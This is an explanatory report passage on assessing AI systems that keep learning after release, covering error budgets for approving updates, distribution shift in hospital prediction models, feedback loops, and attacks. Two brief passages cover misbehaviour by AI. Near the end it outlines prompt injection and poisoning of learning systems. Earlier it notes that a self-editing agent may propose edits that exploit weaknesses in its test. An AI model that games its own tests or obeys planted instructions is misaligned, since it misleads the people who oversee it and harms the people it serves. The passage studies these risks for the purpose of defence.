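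Statisticians call the permitted loss a non-inferiority margin. The term comes from drug trials that aim to show that a new treatment is not worse than the standard one by more than a set amount. Some margin is usually necessary because no finite trial can prove that two treatments are exactly equal. Patients may also accept a slightly weaker drug that is easier to take. *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes bio-creep as a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard for the next trial.

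Margins in medicine can be wide. Guidelines typically call for a new drug to preserve at least half of the standard drug's effect, or more if a smaller loss would matter to patients, according to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of registered and published trials. If three successive drugs each preserved exactly half, the third would have an eighth of the original effect. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, raises the same concern about stents and implantable valves when trials compare each generation only with earlier ones.

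*A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on the original trials against placebo. The equivalent for software is to compare every update with the first approved version. If the margin is ε, this limits the total loss to ε however many updates there are, whereas comparing each of k updates with its predecessor allows a total loss of kε.

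### Six approval policies

In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed letting makers of medical software agree on rules for changes in advance and then release updates without further review. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated six possible rules. Each simulated product classifies patients as having a condition or not. Its sensitivity is the share of ill patients it identifies, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. An update is acceptable if it beats the reference version on at least one measure and is no more than five percentage points worse on the other.

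The simplest policies approve every update or none. Two others test each update at the 5% level, one against the last approved version and one against the original. The remaining two require an update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. They also use an error budget, which limits the risk of wrong approvals across a series of updates. One caps the expected number of wrong approvals at 0.2 within a window of 15 time steps. The other lets a developer run more tests after showing that a version is strictly better than earlier ones.

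The table gives the average sensitivity, in per cent, over 50 runs of three simulations.

| Policy | Slow decline: final version | Rise and fall: final version | Large improvements: average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | No better than chance | 71.1 | 79.0 |
| Compare with last approved version | 71.5 | 80.1 | 77.1 |
| Compare with original | 77.9 | 74.9 | 77.9 |
| Budget for number of bad approvals | 77.8 | 79.9 | 75.3 |
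| Budget that grows with improvements | 77.7 | 79.9 | 75.7 |
| Never update | 78.8 | 69.7 | 68.2 |

In the slow decline, each proposed update makes one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the measure that gets worse alternates with each update. Each update is acceptable when compared with the version just before it. The policy that compared updates with the last approved version accepted about nine of them and lost about seven points on both measures. The other policies that tested updates lost about one point.

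In the second simulation, the proposed models first improved and then alternately declined and recovered. Comparing each update with the original failed here because, once the product had gained ten points, a version could lose much of that gain and still pass. That comparison protects the performance the product had when it was first approved but not later improvements, while comparing an update with every approved version protects both.

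The drawback of the error budgets was that they slowed improvement. When every proposal was four points better than the current version, all the policies that allowed updates ended at about 80%, but those with budgets took longer to get there. The delay mattered more in a fourth simulation, in which the developer kept retraining a model on a growing set of patients. Sensitivity over the whole run averaged 92% with automatic approval, 82.5% with either budget and 57% with no updates.

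The slow decline came from an imaginary developer who proposed only bad trades. Real medical products have had little opportunity for bio-creep because they rarely change. González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, cite a finding that only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices had reported an update with new data. Composer can change every five hours, so it has far more opportunity for bio-creep.

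Regulators have begun to specify which version of a device should serve as the reference for comparison. Some US manufacturers seek clearance by comparing a new device with one already on the market. If the older device has a predetermined change plan (a description, approved in advance, of the changes it may undergo), they must use the version from before any changes under the plan, according to RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* explains that China's regulator compares retrained medical software with the last registered version and counts a statistically significant difference in performance as a major change. That rule limits how far small losses can add up, as a proposed EU check on cumulative change would, but a manufacturer with a small test set may find no significant difference even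 when performance has worsened. González and colleagues point out that neither US nor EU rules define a deterioration in performance, and they want manufacturers to fix the measures, limits and statistical tests before approval.

### Mistakes that repetition makes likely

A test can also pass an update that breaks the rule, because the sample happens to flatter it. Suppose each harmful update has a 5% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 such updates passes is

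1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Composer could go through 20 releases in just over four days. For most products, 64% is too high an estimate, since some updates are beneficial and a very harmful one has much less than a 5% chance of passing. But a harmful update can also have a higher chance of passing than the developer intended. If 10% of the patients in a drug trial switch to the other treatment, the two groups become more alike. The chance of wrongly passing an inferior drug can then rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%, according to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*. Similarly, a software test full of easy questions that every version answers correctly would make differences between versions harder to detect.

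An error budget deals with repetition by making each test stricter. A developer who plans 20 updates and wants at most a 5% chance of any wrong approval can test each one at the 0.25% level. For a series with no planned end, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, give the kth test a level of

αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)]

where δ is the whole budget. These levels never add up to more than δ. If δ is 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. After a month of five-hourly releases, the level would be about 0.0002%.

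Stricter tests also reject more good updates. Wu and colleagues calculated that, with at most 512 comparisons between the old and new versions, the chance of accepting a genuine improvement was 28.7% at the 5% level and 4.6% at the stricter level used for the tenth test. A better test at that stricter level could raise the chance to no more than 14.6% with the same amount of data.

The 15-step window in the earlier simulations avoids this problem by restoring used budget after a while, but it limits errors only within each window. Feng and colleagues concluded that their automatic policies could not control errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of improvement. They suggested that experts could examine the product thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approval in between. This would be scheduled reassessment, but the simulations do not establish the right interval.

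### Sequential tests and looser budgets

In an ordinary test, the tester fixes the number of comparisons in advance, because someone who keeps checking the results and stops at a favourable moment gets extra chances to approve a bad update. Sequential tests allow repeated checking. The version that Wu and colleagues use works like a bet that the update is an improvement. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and, after each comparison, multiplies it by 1 + λX, where X is the new version's score minus the old one's and λ is the fraction of the stake at risk. The tester approves the update if the stake reaches 1/α. If the new version is no better, the stake does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches this threshold is at most α. The threshold is 20 at the 5% level and 2,200 at the tenth test in the schedule above.

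They tried this on 2,000 simulated runs, each with 40 rounds of proposed changes to a numerical solver. A quick check on eight problems let through at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs. The sequential test with an error budget let none through, and the final solvers handled 77.7% of problems instead of 75.8%, but it required 8.9 times as many evaluations as the quick check. A sequential test at a flat 5% level, with no overall budget, also let none through and needed fewer evaluations than the budgeted test, so the benefit in this case came from testing each change more thoroughly. In a second set of simulations, the budget did reduce errors, but nearly all the errors it prevented were changes with no effect, and the resulting systems performed worse because they had missed some improvements.

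A looser kind of budget limits the share of approved updates that are bad, rather than the chance of approving any bad update. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, applied one to AI agents that revised their own instructions, memory and tools over 30 rounds. Under this budget, 2.8% of approved updates brought no real improvement, compared with 45.6% under a simple rule that approved any update with a higher test score. Two versions of the stricter method from Wu and colleagues approved only three updates in total across all the runs.

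The agents' final scores differed much less than those error rates. Scores rose by an average of 23.6 points under the simple rule and 24.8 under the new one, across six combinations of task and model. They were less stable under the simple rule, where the worst fall from an earlier peak averaged 5.0 points, compared with 0.05 under the new one. The new rule also rejected most good updates, approving 11% to 21% of them depending on the task and model.

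Gao and colleagues set a margin of ten points below the current version, so an update that loses nine points does not count as an error. A long series of such updates would still satisfy their guarantee, although hardly any losses occurred in the experiments. An error budget therefore offers little protection against bio-creep unless the developer also chooses a suitable reference version.

### Reusing the same test data

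The 64% calculation assumes an independent sample for each test. Good test data are expensive, especially in medicine, so developers are tempted to reuse a test set. Any set contains accidental patterns. In the practice's test messages, for instance, the urgent ones might be shorter than usual. An update that exploits such a pattern scores well, passes and becomes the basis for the next update. After several rounds, the developer has fitted the product to the test set without training on it.

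*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulates an extreme case in which no change could improve the original model. The developer tried 50 changes, tested each at the 10% significance level on the same 100 cases and, whenever one was approved, pushed further in the same direction. The chance of approving at least one inferior change was 75%. The researchers measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. By the end, the AUC appeared to have risen by at least 0.02 in the tests, but the true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average.

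Reusing test data safely requires limiting what the developer learns from each test. Feng and colleagues propose methods in which the developer learns only whether an update passed. But each result can still lead to a different next proposal, so a series of 15 tests has 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible updates. Dividing the error budget equally among them is safe but very strict. The improved methods pass the budget from an approved update to later ones, and the better two also account for the similarity between successive models. With 800 test cases and mostly beneficial updates, equal division approved two updates on average, while the improved methods approved between 4.5 and 5.5. The drawback of pass-or-fail results is that a developer whose update fails does not learn by how much, or for which patients.

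Gao and colleagues instead raise the standard for approval when test examples have probably appeared before. Without this correction, 23% of approved updates in one setting brought no improvement. A strong enough correction reduced that to zero. But they have no method for calculating the right strength from the data, and too strong a correction blocks useful updates.

### Fresh data and changing conditions

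Fresh test data avoid the problem of reuse, but someone has to collect them and establish the right answers, which takes longer for some systems than others. Programmers accept or reject a coding suggestion within seconds, but for one blood test that Feng, Emerson and Simon describe, the right answer is whether a doctor diagnoses cancer within 30 months. A developer could therefore wait more than two years to find out whether an update had helped.

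Even fresh data may not represent future use, and the guarantees behind these error budgets generally assume that the population stays the same. In another simulation by Feng, Emerson and Simon, the ranking of the models changed over time, and a policy with an error budget approved models while they temporarily looked better. By the end, sensitivity was 63% under this policy, compared with 77% for a product that never changed. The averages over the whole run were closer, at 69% and 71%.

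An update can also change the conditions under which it is tested. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) combines a sequential test with an error budget for an agent that edits its own settings. The statistical parts are well established, but the paper does not prove that the combination is safe. Each edit changes the test conditions, and the agent may come to propose edits that exploit weaknesses in the test.

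Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, designed a policy for approving updates when populations change. The policy uses monitoring data to learn how readily to approve updates, and it can decline to make a prediction when no available model is good enough. The experiments also show that too much caution can make predictions worse. When a model trained on Yelp reviews from January 2008 was then frozen, its average error in predicting star ratings rose from 0.85 stars to 1.15 after about ten years. On hospital records from a similar period, approving every retrained model without a test gave the lowest average loss, 0.075, compared with about 0.08 for the best policies that tested updates. Feng still considers automatic approval too risky in practice, since a hospital could not know in advance that its updates would turn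 out so well.

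## How far the conditions of use depart from the conditions of training

The institute's second variable is how closely the environment where a system is used resembles the one where its developer trained it. Most mismatches are less obvious than the cleaning robot's move from an office to a nursery. For example, the data reaching a hospital's software change when the hospital buys a new scanner, redesigns the form that nurses fill in or starts taking patients from another town. Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between a system's training data and the data it receives in use.

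A product that keeps learning may recover from a shift in conditions by learning from the new data, or it may learn the wrong thing. Which happens depends partly on the kind of shift.

### Three kinds of shift

Let x stand for what a hospital's software receives about a patient, such as age, temperature and blood results. Let y be the outcome it tries to predict, for example whether the patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If p describes the training data, the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes splits in two ways:

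p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Let q describe the same quantities in use. The three standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines them compactly.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relationship to the outcome does not, so q(x) ≠ p(x) and q(y | x) = p(y | x). Suppose a developer trains a model at a general hospital and sells it to a specialist heart centre, where many more patients have high levels of a blood marker for strain on the heart. A patient with given readings has the same risk in both places. But patients with high levels were rare in the training data, so the model may be less accurate for them.

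In label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, but patients with and without it look the same as before, so q(y) ≠ p(y) and q(x | y) = p(x | y). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports sepsis rates between 2.2% and 7.1% at four US health systems. If an alarm detects 60% of septic patients and wrongly goes off for 10% of the others, 31% of its alarms are correct at the higher rate but only 12% at the lower rate, though the alarm itself has not changed. This is the easiest shift to correct if the developer knows the new rate, because adjusting the assumed rate in the model's calculation is often enough.

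In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, so q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x). This happened at a US hospital when COVID-19 arrived. Fever had been a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, but many patients now had a fever because of COVID-19. Daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% while true cases fell, and the hospital had to withdraw the algorithm, according to *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare*. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained on COVID-19 patients before vaccination, which would greatly overestimate the risk of death once most patients had been vaccinated.

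Real changes often combine more than one kind of shift. The pandemic brought in more patients with fever and also changed what a fever was likely to mean. A hospital can also cause a shift while its patients stay the same. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) examines changes in when staff take measurements and which ones they record. For example, if doctors order a certain blood test only for patients who worry them, the existence of a result is a warning sign, but it stops being one once the hospital orders the test for everyone.

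### What limits the error in use

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a model can do after such a move. For a model h that gives yes-or-no answers,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

where S is the training environment and T is the place of use. The term ε_S(h) is the model's error rate in the training environment, which an ordinary test before release estimates.

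The term d(S, T) is the divergence between the training inputs and the inputs in use. Any two models that the developer could have chosen will disagree about some patients in the training data and some patients in use. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two rates of disagreement across all such pairs. If one pair disagrees on 4% of training records and 14% of records in use, and no pair has a wider gap, then ½ d is 0.10. Counting disagreements does not require knowing which patients had sepsis, so unlabelled records are enough. Checking every pair is impractical, but a developer can approximate the divergence by training a classifier to tell training records from records in use. The more easily it separates them, the larger the divergence.

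The last term, λ, is the error rate in training plus the error rate in use for the single model that makes this sum smallest. It is small if one model works well in both settings. With a training error of 5%, half the divergence at 10% and λ at 4%, the error in use is at most 19% and could be much lower.

The proof compares h with the best joint model, h\*. In use, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate in use is at most ½ d higher than on the training data, where they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding the error rates and ½ d gives the three terms.

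Since λ includes the error of h\* in use, nobody can measure it without correct answers for cases from the field. A hospital can collect a million new patient records and estimate the divergence very precisely, but it still needs to know which of those patients had sepsis to measure λ. Without diagnoses, an assessor has to assume λ is small.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that no method can always prevent a model that does well in training from failing in the field. In one of its examples, training cases and field cases alternate along a line, like odd and even house numbers, and every training case is negative while every field case is positive. If the points are close together, the two sets of inputs look almost identical to a simple model that divides the line at one point. No input occurs in both sets, so the example also meets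 the definition of covariate shift. Yet a model of this kind that makes no errors in training gets nearly every field case wrong.

The example is contrived, but its reasoning also applies to hospitals. Detailed patient records are almost never identical, so it is very hard to check directly whether identical patients have identical risks in two places.

### Measuring a change in the inputs

Companies often summarise a change in inputs with the population stability index. They sort the training data into groups, calculate each group's share p, do the same for recent data to get q, and add up

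Σ (q − p) ln(q / p)

Suppose that 50% of a model's training patients were under 50, 30% were between 50 and 70, and 20% were older. A year later, the shares among the patients it is used on are 30%, 30% and 40%. The population stability index adds up one term for each age group. The youngest group contributes (0.3 − 0.5) ln(0.3 / 0.5) ≈ 0.10, the middle group contributes 0, and the oldest contributes (0.4 − 0.2) ln(0.4 / 0.2) ≈ 0.14, so the index is about 0.24.

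The change's effect on accuracy depends on how well the model does in each group. If its accuracy is 95% for the youngest patients, 90% for the middle group and 80% for the oldest, overall accuracy has fallen from 90.5% to 87.5%. The index measures the size of a change but not whether it matters. If the population had shifted from the older mix to the younger one, the index would have been the same, because swapping p and q leaves the formula unchanged, but accuracy would have risen by three percentage points.

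If the age groups stay at 50%, 30% and 20%, the index is zero. If a new infection with similar symptoms then lowers the model's accuracy by ten points in every group, to 85%, 80% and 70%, overall accuracy drops to 80.5%. This is a far bigger loss than the one that came with an index of 0.24. A finer index that also covered symptoms might detect part of the change. No index built only from inputs can detect pure concept drift, because pure concept drift leaves the inputs unchanged.

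Other detectors have the same limitation if they use only inputs. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two datasets by the share of patients below each value of a measurement, such as age, and takes the largest gap. In the ageing population above, the gap is 20 points. In *Safe AI for health and beyond*, Abroshan, Burkhart and colleagues describe a software package that combines this test with classifiers trained to distinguish old data from new. With enough records, such tests will also flag differences too small to affect anyone's care.

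Some detectors monitor results over time. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running total of how far each day's figure exceeds its expected value, minus a small allowance, and resets to zero if the total would become negative. If a hospital expects 10 wrong alerts a day, allows 1 extra and gets 12 every day, the total grows by 1 each day. With an alarm limit of 8, the chart gives a warning on the eighth day, even though 12 wrong alerts on any one day would look unremarkable. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* cites uses of such charts for medical AI, along with methods that monitor the model's predictions or compressed versions of its images.

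Checking a random sample of cases is slower than using input detectors, but it measures accuracy directly. With 400 checked cases and an accuracy near 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points. A sample of that size would clearly show a ten-point fall in accuracy, but a three-point fall could be hard to tell from chance. Input detectors are therefore most useful for deciding when and where to check more cases.

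### What happened to models in use

A developer's test results can overstate how well a model will perform in use. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported results for a sepsis model from Epic Systems, whose patient-record software many US hospitals use. Across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, the model's AUC for ranking patients by risk was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. This was substantially worse than Epic had reported. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, yet it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

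Distribution shift was only part of the problem. Wong and colleagues mention other possible causes, including the model's use of antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors usually order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so such a model's predictions may partly repeat their conclusion.

The later study is better evidence of how location affects performance, because it measured the original model in the same way at all four health systems. The model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's second version, which each site had adjusted to its own past patients, did better at all of them, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. Even so, the alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. In August 2025, more than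 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

Comparisons of this kind can mislead if the scoring method changes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version, without local adjustment, at three hospitals near Boston. They measured an AUC of 0.86 when they scored each hospital stay by its highest prediction, but 0.62 for the same patients when they scored the predictions hour by hour, as staff would see them. A hospital that compared its own hourly figure with a supplier's per-stay figure could wrongly conclude that the model had badly deteriorated.

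All of these studies compare places or methods. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four models in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds. The table compares their results before release with those from the seventh month of use onwards. Calibration is the match between predicted risks and actual frequencies. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope generally means high predictions are too high and low ones too low.

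| Model's task | AUC before release | AUC in later use | Calibration slope before release | Calibration slope in later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Risk of a bad outcome, from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

During the first six months, the ward and sepsis models still ranked patients nearly as well as before, with AUC falling by only 0.01, but their calibration slopes had already dropped to 0.88 and 0.86. An assessor who checked only the ranking would probably have passed them. However, staff act on fixed thresholds, so a distorted risk score can change who gets attention.

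Changes in the patients explained little of this decline. On a standardised scale, the association with worse calibration across the four models was between −0.03 and −0.06 for demographic change and between −0.21 and −0.42 for missing inputs. The missing inputs were mostly time-sensitive data, such as recent vital signs and laboratory results that had not arrived when the model ran. A simple count of empty fields would have detected the decline much better than an index of age groups. The study covers only four models in one organisation, and its associations do not prove that missing data caused the decline. But they suggest that "the environment" in the institute's second variable should include the hospital's computers and paperwork.

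Deterioration is common in other studies too, though not universal. Vela and colleagues found it in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields. *High Time for Pathology AI* warns against treating that figure as the share of pathology tools that will deteriorate, because the study tested selected combinations, not products on sale. Abroshan and colleagues trained models to predict breast cancer survival, using US registry data from different years. Some older models did better than ones trained on more recent patients or on more data, so age alone is an unreliable reason to replace a model.

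### Language-model agents

The hospital models receive a fixed list of inputs, and a hospital can compare each one with its value in the training data. A language-model agent receives free text, documents and the results of its own actions, and there is no obvious equivalent of an index of age groups for these inputs.

The conditions of use may also lack a clear baseline for comparison. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), points out that general-purpose systems usually lack an initial assessment tied to a defined purpose. Without one, nobody has specified the conditions from which later use might depart. Even a system with a narrow purpose can end up being used for something else. In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a tool approved for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs, then uses it for every job it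 advertises. The software has not changed, but the applicants are different, and a strong application for a shop job may be a weak one for an accounting job.

Evidence on how agents cope with such changes comes mainly from experiments. When agents in tests by Das and colleagues turned a one-off instruction into a standing rule, the lesson had been correct in the conditions where they learned it. Assessors therefore have at least two sets of training conditions to compare with a learning agent's present use: those of the original model and those in which the agent picked up its later habits.

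### When a system changes the data it learns from

The changes in the environment described so far arise independently of the system's predictions. Predictions can also change the environment, because people act on them. Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

Suppose 40% of a certain group of patients would deteriorate without treatment. Staff treat everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, and treatment lowers the risk to 10%. The first model correctly predicts 40%, so staff treat the group and only 10% deteriorate. The hospital then retrains the model on these records. The new model predicts 10%, so staff stop treating the group and 40% deteriorate. Retraining on the new records restores the original prediction and the cycle repeats, so every second model does harm even though each one fits its training records perfectly.

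The result is less extreme if staff respond gradually. Suppose that more intensive care for patients with a higher predicted risk, r, brings their actual risk to 0.4 − 0.5r. Successive rounds of retraining then give predictions of 40%, 20%, 30% and 25%, before settling at about 27%. Retraining then changes nothing, because the prediction matches the outcome. But 27% is the risk for patients who get extra care because of the model, and a doctor who took it as the risk without that care would be badly misled. If staff responded so strongly that each extra point of predicted risk cut the actual risk by more than a point, the predictions would swing more widely with each round.

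Even without retraining, a model that works well can appear to be failing if doctors act on its alerts and prevent the events it predicts. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated this effect. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was about 40% too low and the measured share of correct alerts was about 65% too low, even though the models had not deteriorated.

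Their correction estimates what would have happened without the model. If A is the group that triggers an alert, D the bad outcome and C the model's effect on how often D happens among all patients, then

corrected share of correct alerts = P(D | A) − C / P(A)

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, a model issues alerts for 100. Without the model, 40 of the 100 would have deteriorated, but treatment saves 30 of them, so the observed share of correct alerts is 10%. The effect C is −30/1,000, or −0.03, and P(A) is 0.1, so the formula gives 0.10 + 0.30 = 40%, the share that would have deteriorated without the model. Estimating C from real records is difficult because it requires data on everything that influences both treatment and outcome. The method also assumes that the model affects doctors only through its alerts. A hospital could instead hide the alerts for a random group of patients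 and track their outcomes, but that is hard to defend once the alerts are known to help.

Conversely, a harmful model can appear to perform very well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that used to give radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer but decides to reserve it for those with the best predicted survival. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to it. If six-month survival was 70% for slow-growing tumours and 40% for fast-growing ones when everyone was treated, and it falls to 20% for fast-growing ones without treatment, the gap between the groups widens from 30 to 50 points. The model then separates survivors from non-survivors better than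 before because its use has harmed the patients with fast-growing tumours.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that such cases do not require extreme assumptions, though their main results cover a simple setting with two kinds of patient and a previous policy of treating everybody or nobody. In that setting, a rise in the AUC can accompany harm or benefit, depending on the earlier policy and on whether staff treat the patients predicted to do well or those predicted to do badly. They also show that a model that is perfectly calibrated both before and after release is useless for treatment decisions, because it cannot have changed any outcomes. A rule that withdrew products whenever their accuracy fell could therefore remove some that were saving lives.

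Alerts may also influence the recorded diagnosis. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if doctors had ordered a body-fluid culture and antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, and the record would then appear to confirm the alert. In the study, sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier rates after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small. A model that trained continually on such records could still amplify the effect over time.

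### When one system's update is another's shift

Another AI system can cause a shift. CERRE describes a hospital with four AI products from different suppliers, each assessed separately. System A estimates a patient's risk before an operation. System B uses that estimate when it suggests doses of anaesthetic. On the ward, System C monitors vital signs and sets tighter alarm limits for patients System A classed as high-risk. System D uses System C's warnings to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

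A's supplier then recalibrates A on newer patients, following a plan it declared in advance, which makes A more accurate for elderly people. But B and C were tested with the old scores, and the same score now corresponds to a different kind of patient. Suppose A used to overestimate the risk for elderly patients. After the update, many of them move to a lower risk class, and C gives them looser alarm limits. Those limits may have been safe for the patients who used to be in that class but too loose for the new ones. C then warns staff later, and D may free a bed too soon, even though every supplier's product passed its own tests.

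For C, this is like any other distribution shift, except that it happens overnight and on a date someone knows in advance. The hospital could ask A's supplier for notice and rerun C's tests with the new scores before the switch. That is much harder if A learns continually, because there may be no single switch to announce. If B and C also learn, they will adjust to A's new scores, and C's adjustment will change what D receives. Testing each product separately would not show how such a chain behaves.

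### When learning cures drift and when it follows drift into error

A learning system has the best chance of keeping up with a shift if the change is real and lasting and the correct answers arrive soon. If the sepsis alarm that failed during the pandemic had kept learning, it might have recovered, because its training data would have included more and more feverish patients without sepsis, and the weight it gave to fever would have fallen. The speed of recovery depends on how long outcomes take to arrive, because until then a learning model has no more information about a concept drift than a frozen one. For the models that Kopanitsa followed, outcomes took one to three days for deterioration on the ward and two to eight weeks for outpatient diagnoses.

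A developer can shorten the wait for outcomes by using an earlier one as a substitute. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests monitoring how well a model for 30-day survival predicts survival to five days. This should work for early warnings, but training on the substitute is riskier, since a new treatment might help more patients survive five days without changing how many survive 30.

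Some developers try to adapt a system without correct answers for new patients, by giving more weight to old training examples that resemble current patients. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues constructed pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, although this reweighting greatly improves performance on one and ruins it on the other. A developer facing one of these tasks could not tell from the data whether reweighting would help or harm.

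The cause of a shift also matters. If laboratory results start arriving late because of a fault in the hospital's network, a learning model will gradually rely less on them. Its accuracy may recover a little, which hides the fault. When an engineer repairs the network, the model will be poorly suited to the restored data. Repairing the network first would have been cheaper and safer. *High Time for Pathology AI* therefore recommends retraining only after someone has investigated why performance changed.

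Temporary shifts cause a similar problem. Because of the forgetting described earlier, a model that adapts fully to a winter of influenza may lose some of what it needs for the summer. Mixing old cases into each update helps, but González and colleagues note that privacy law can require a developer to delete old patient data, and that retraining the largest models from scratch may cost too much. One alternative they describe is to keep several versions of the model and choose the most suitable one for each case.

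Learning is most dangerous when the system's own actions have affected the outcomes it learns from. In the ward example, more data and faster updates would only have made the predictions alternate more quickly. The remedy there is to record who received treatment and estimate what would have happened otherwise, or to keep some outcomes beyond the system's influence. The amount of new data does not help distinguish this case from an ordinary shift that learning would correct for.

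A hospital can run a frozen copy of the approved version silently on the same patients to help work out why a learning system has got worse. The sites in the study by Wong and colleagues similarly kept calculating scores from Epic's old model in the background. If both versions get worse, conditions at the hospital have probably changed in a way that learning has not fixed. If only the learning version gets worse, its updates are the more likely cause. The comparison is less informative when the learning version's alerts change treatment, because both versions are then scored against outcomes that the learning version has influenced.

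## Manipulation of what the system learns, and malicious use

Unlike the shifts described so far, the third variable involves people who want the system to fail, or who want to use a working system to harm someone else. The Future of Life Institute asked officials to consider adversarial examples and malicious use together. It did not list poisoning, which means planting data, feedback or memories so that a system learns something harmful. It does raise the problem elsewhere in its comments, where it discusses a customer who deliberately trains a product to misbehave and suggests that the producer might then escape liability. Poisoning needs separate treatment because it depends far more on the system's ability to learn than adversarial examples and malicious use do.

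### What each kind of abuse needs and leaves behind

In the notation used earlier, a system's answers come from p(· | z, x), where x is the input and z is everything the system carries forward. An adversarial example is a specially built x. Poisoning alters z, so ordinary inputs later get bad answers. In malicious use, x and z can both be normal, and the harm comes from what the person does with the output.

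| | What the person needs | What changes | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Control of one input, and usually some knowledge of the model or many attempts | The input | Nothing, if the system is frozen |
| Poisoning | A way to get records into whatever the system learns from | The weights or the stored notes | The planted lesson, until someone removes it or later learning wears it away |
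| Malicious use | Access to the system | Nothing in the system | Harm to other people, and perhaps a record from which the system learns |

Adversarial examples exploit errors that ordinary tests rarely find, so a product can do well on thousands of randomly chosen pictures and still fail on one that somebody has designed. Suppose an image classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.02 or −0.02, adds up the results and answers "floor" if the total is above zero. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in a random direction, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, typically moves the total by only about 0.02, because most of the changes cancel out. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change so that they all add up. The total then moves by 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2, a hundred times as far, and the picture still looks the same to a person. Real networks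 are more complicated, but many behave roughly this way over small changes.

The closest equivalent for language models is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will read. The attacker does not need to log in to the victim's account.

Safety and security reviews can both miss such attacks. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US Department of Defense and its research contractors, describes a safety board that approves a robot's mechanical parts without considering that a doctored sensor input could cause a dangerous movement. A security team may check the software for familiar weaknesses but never try to fool the model. The paper treats poisoning as an attack during training and adversarial examples as attacks at run time. That division works for a system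 that doesn't learn after deployment, but a system that learns in use is training while it runs, so a single hostile input can be both an adversarial example and a means of poisoning.

### How a passing attack becomes a lasting one

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a learning system's state as changing after each exchange according to the input, the output and any feedback, r. As a formula,

zₜ₊₁ = U(zₜ, xₜ, yₜ, rₜ)

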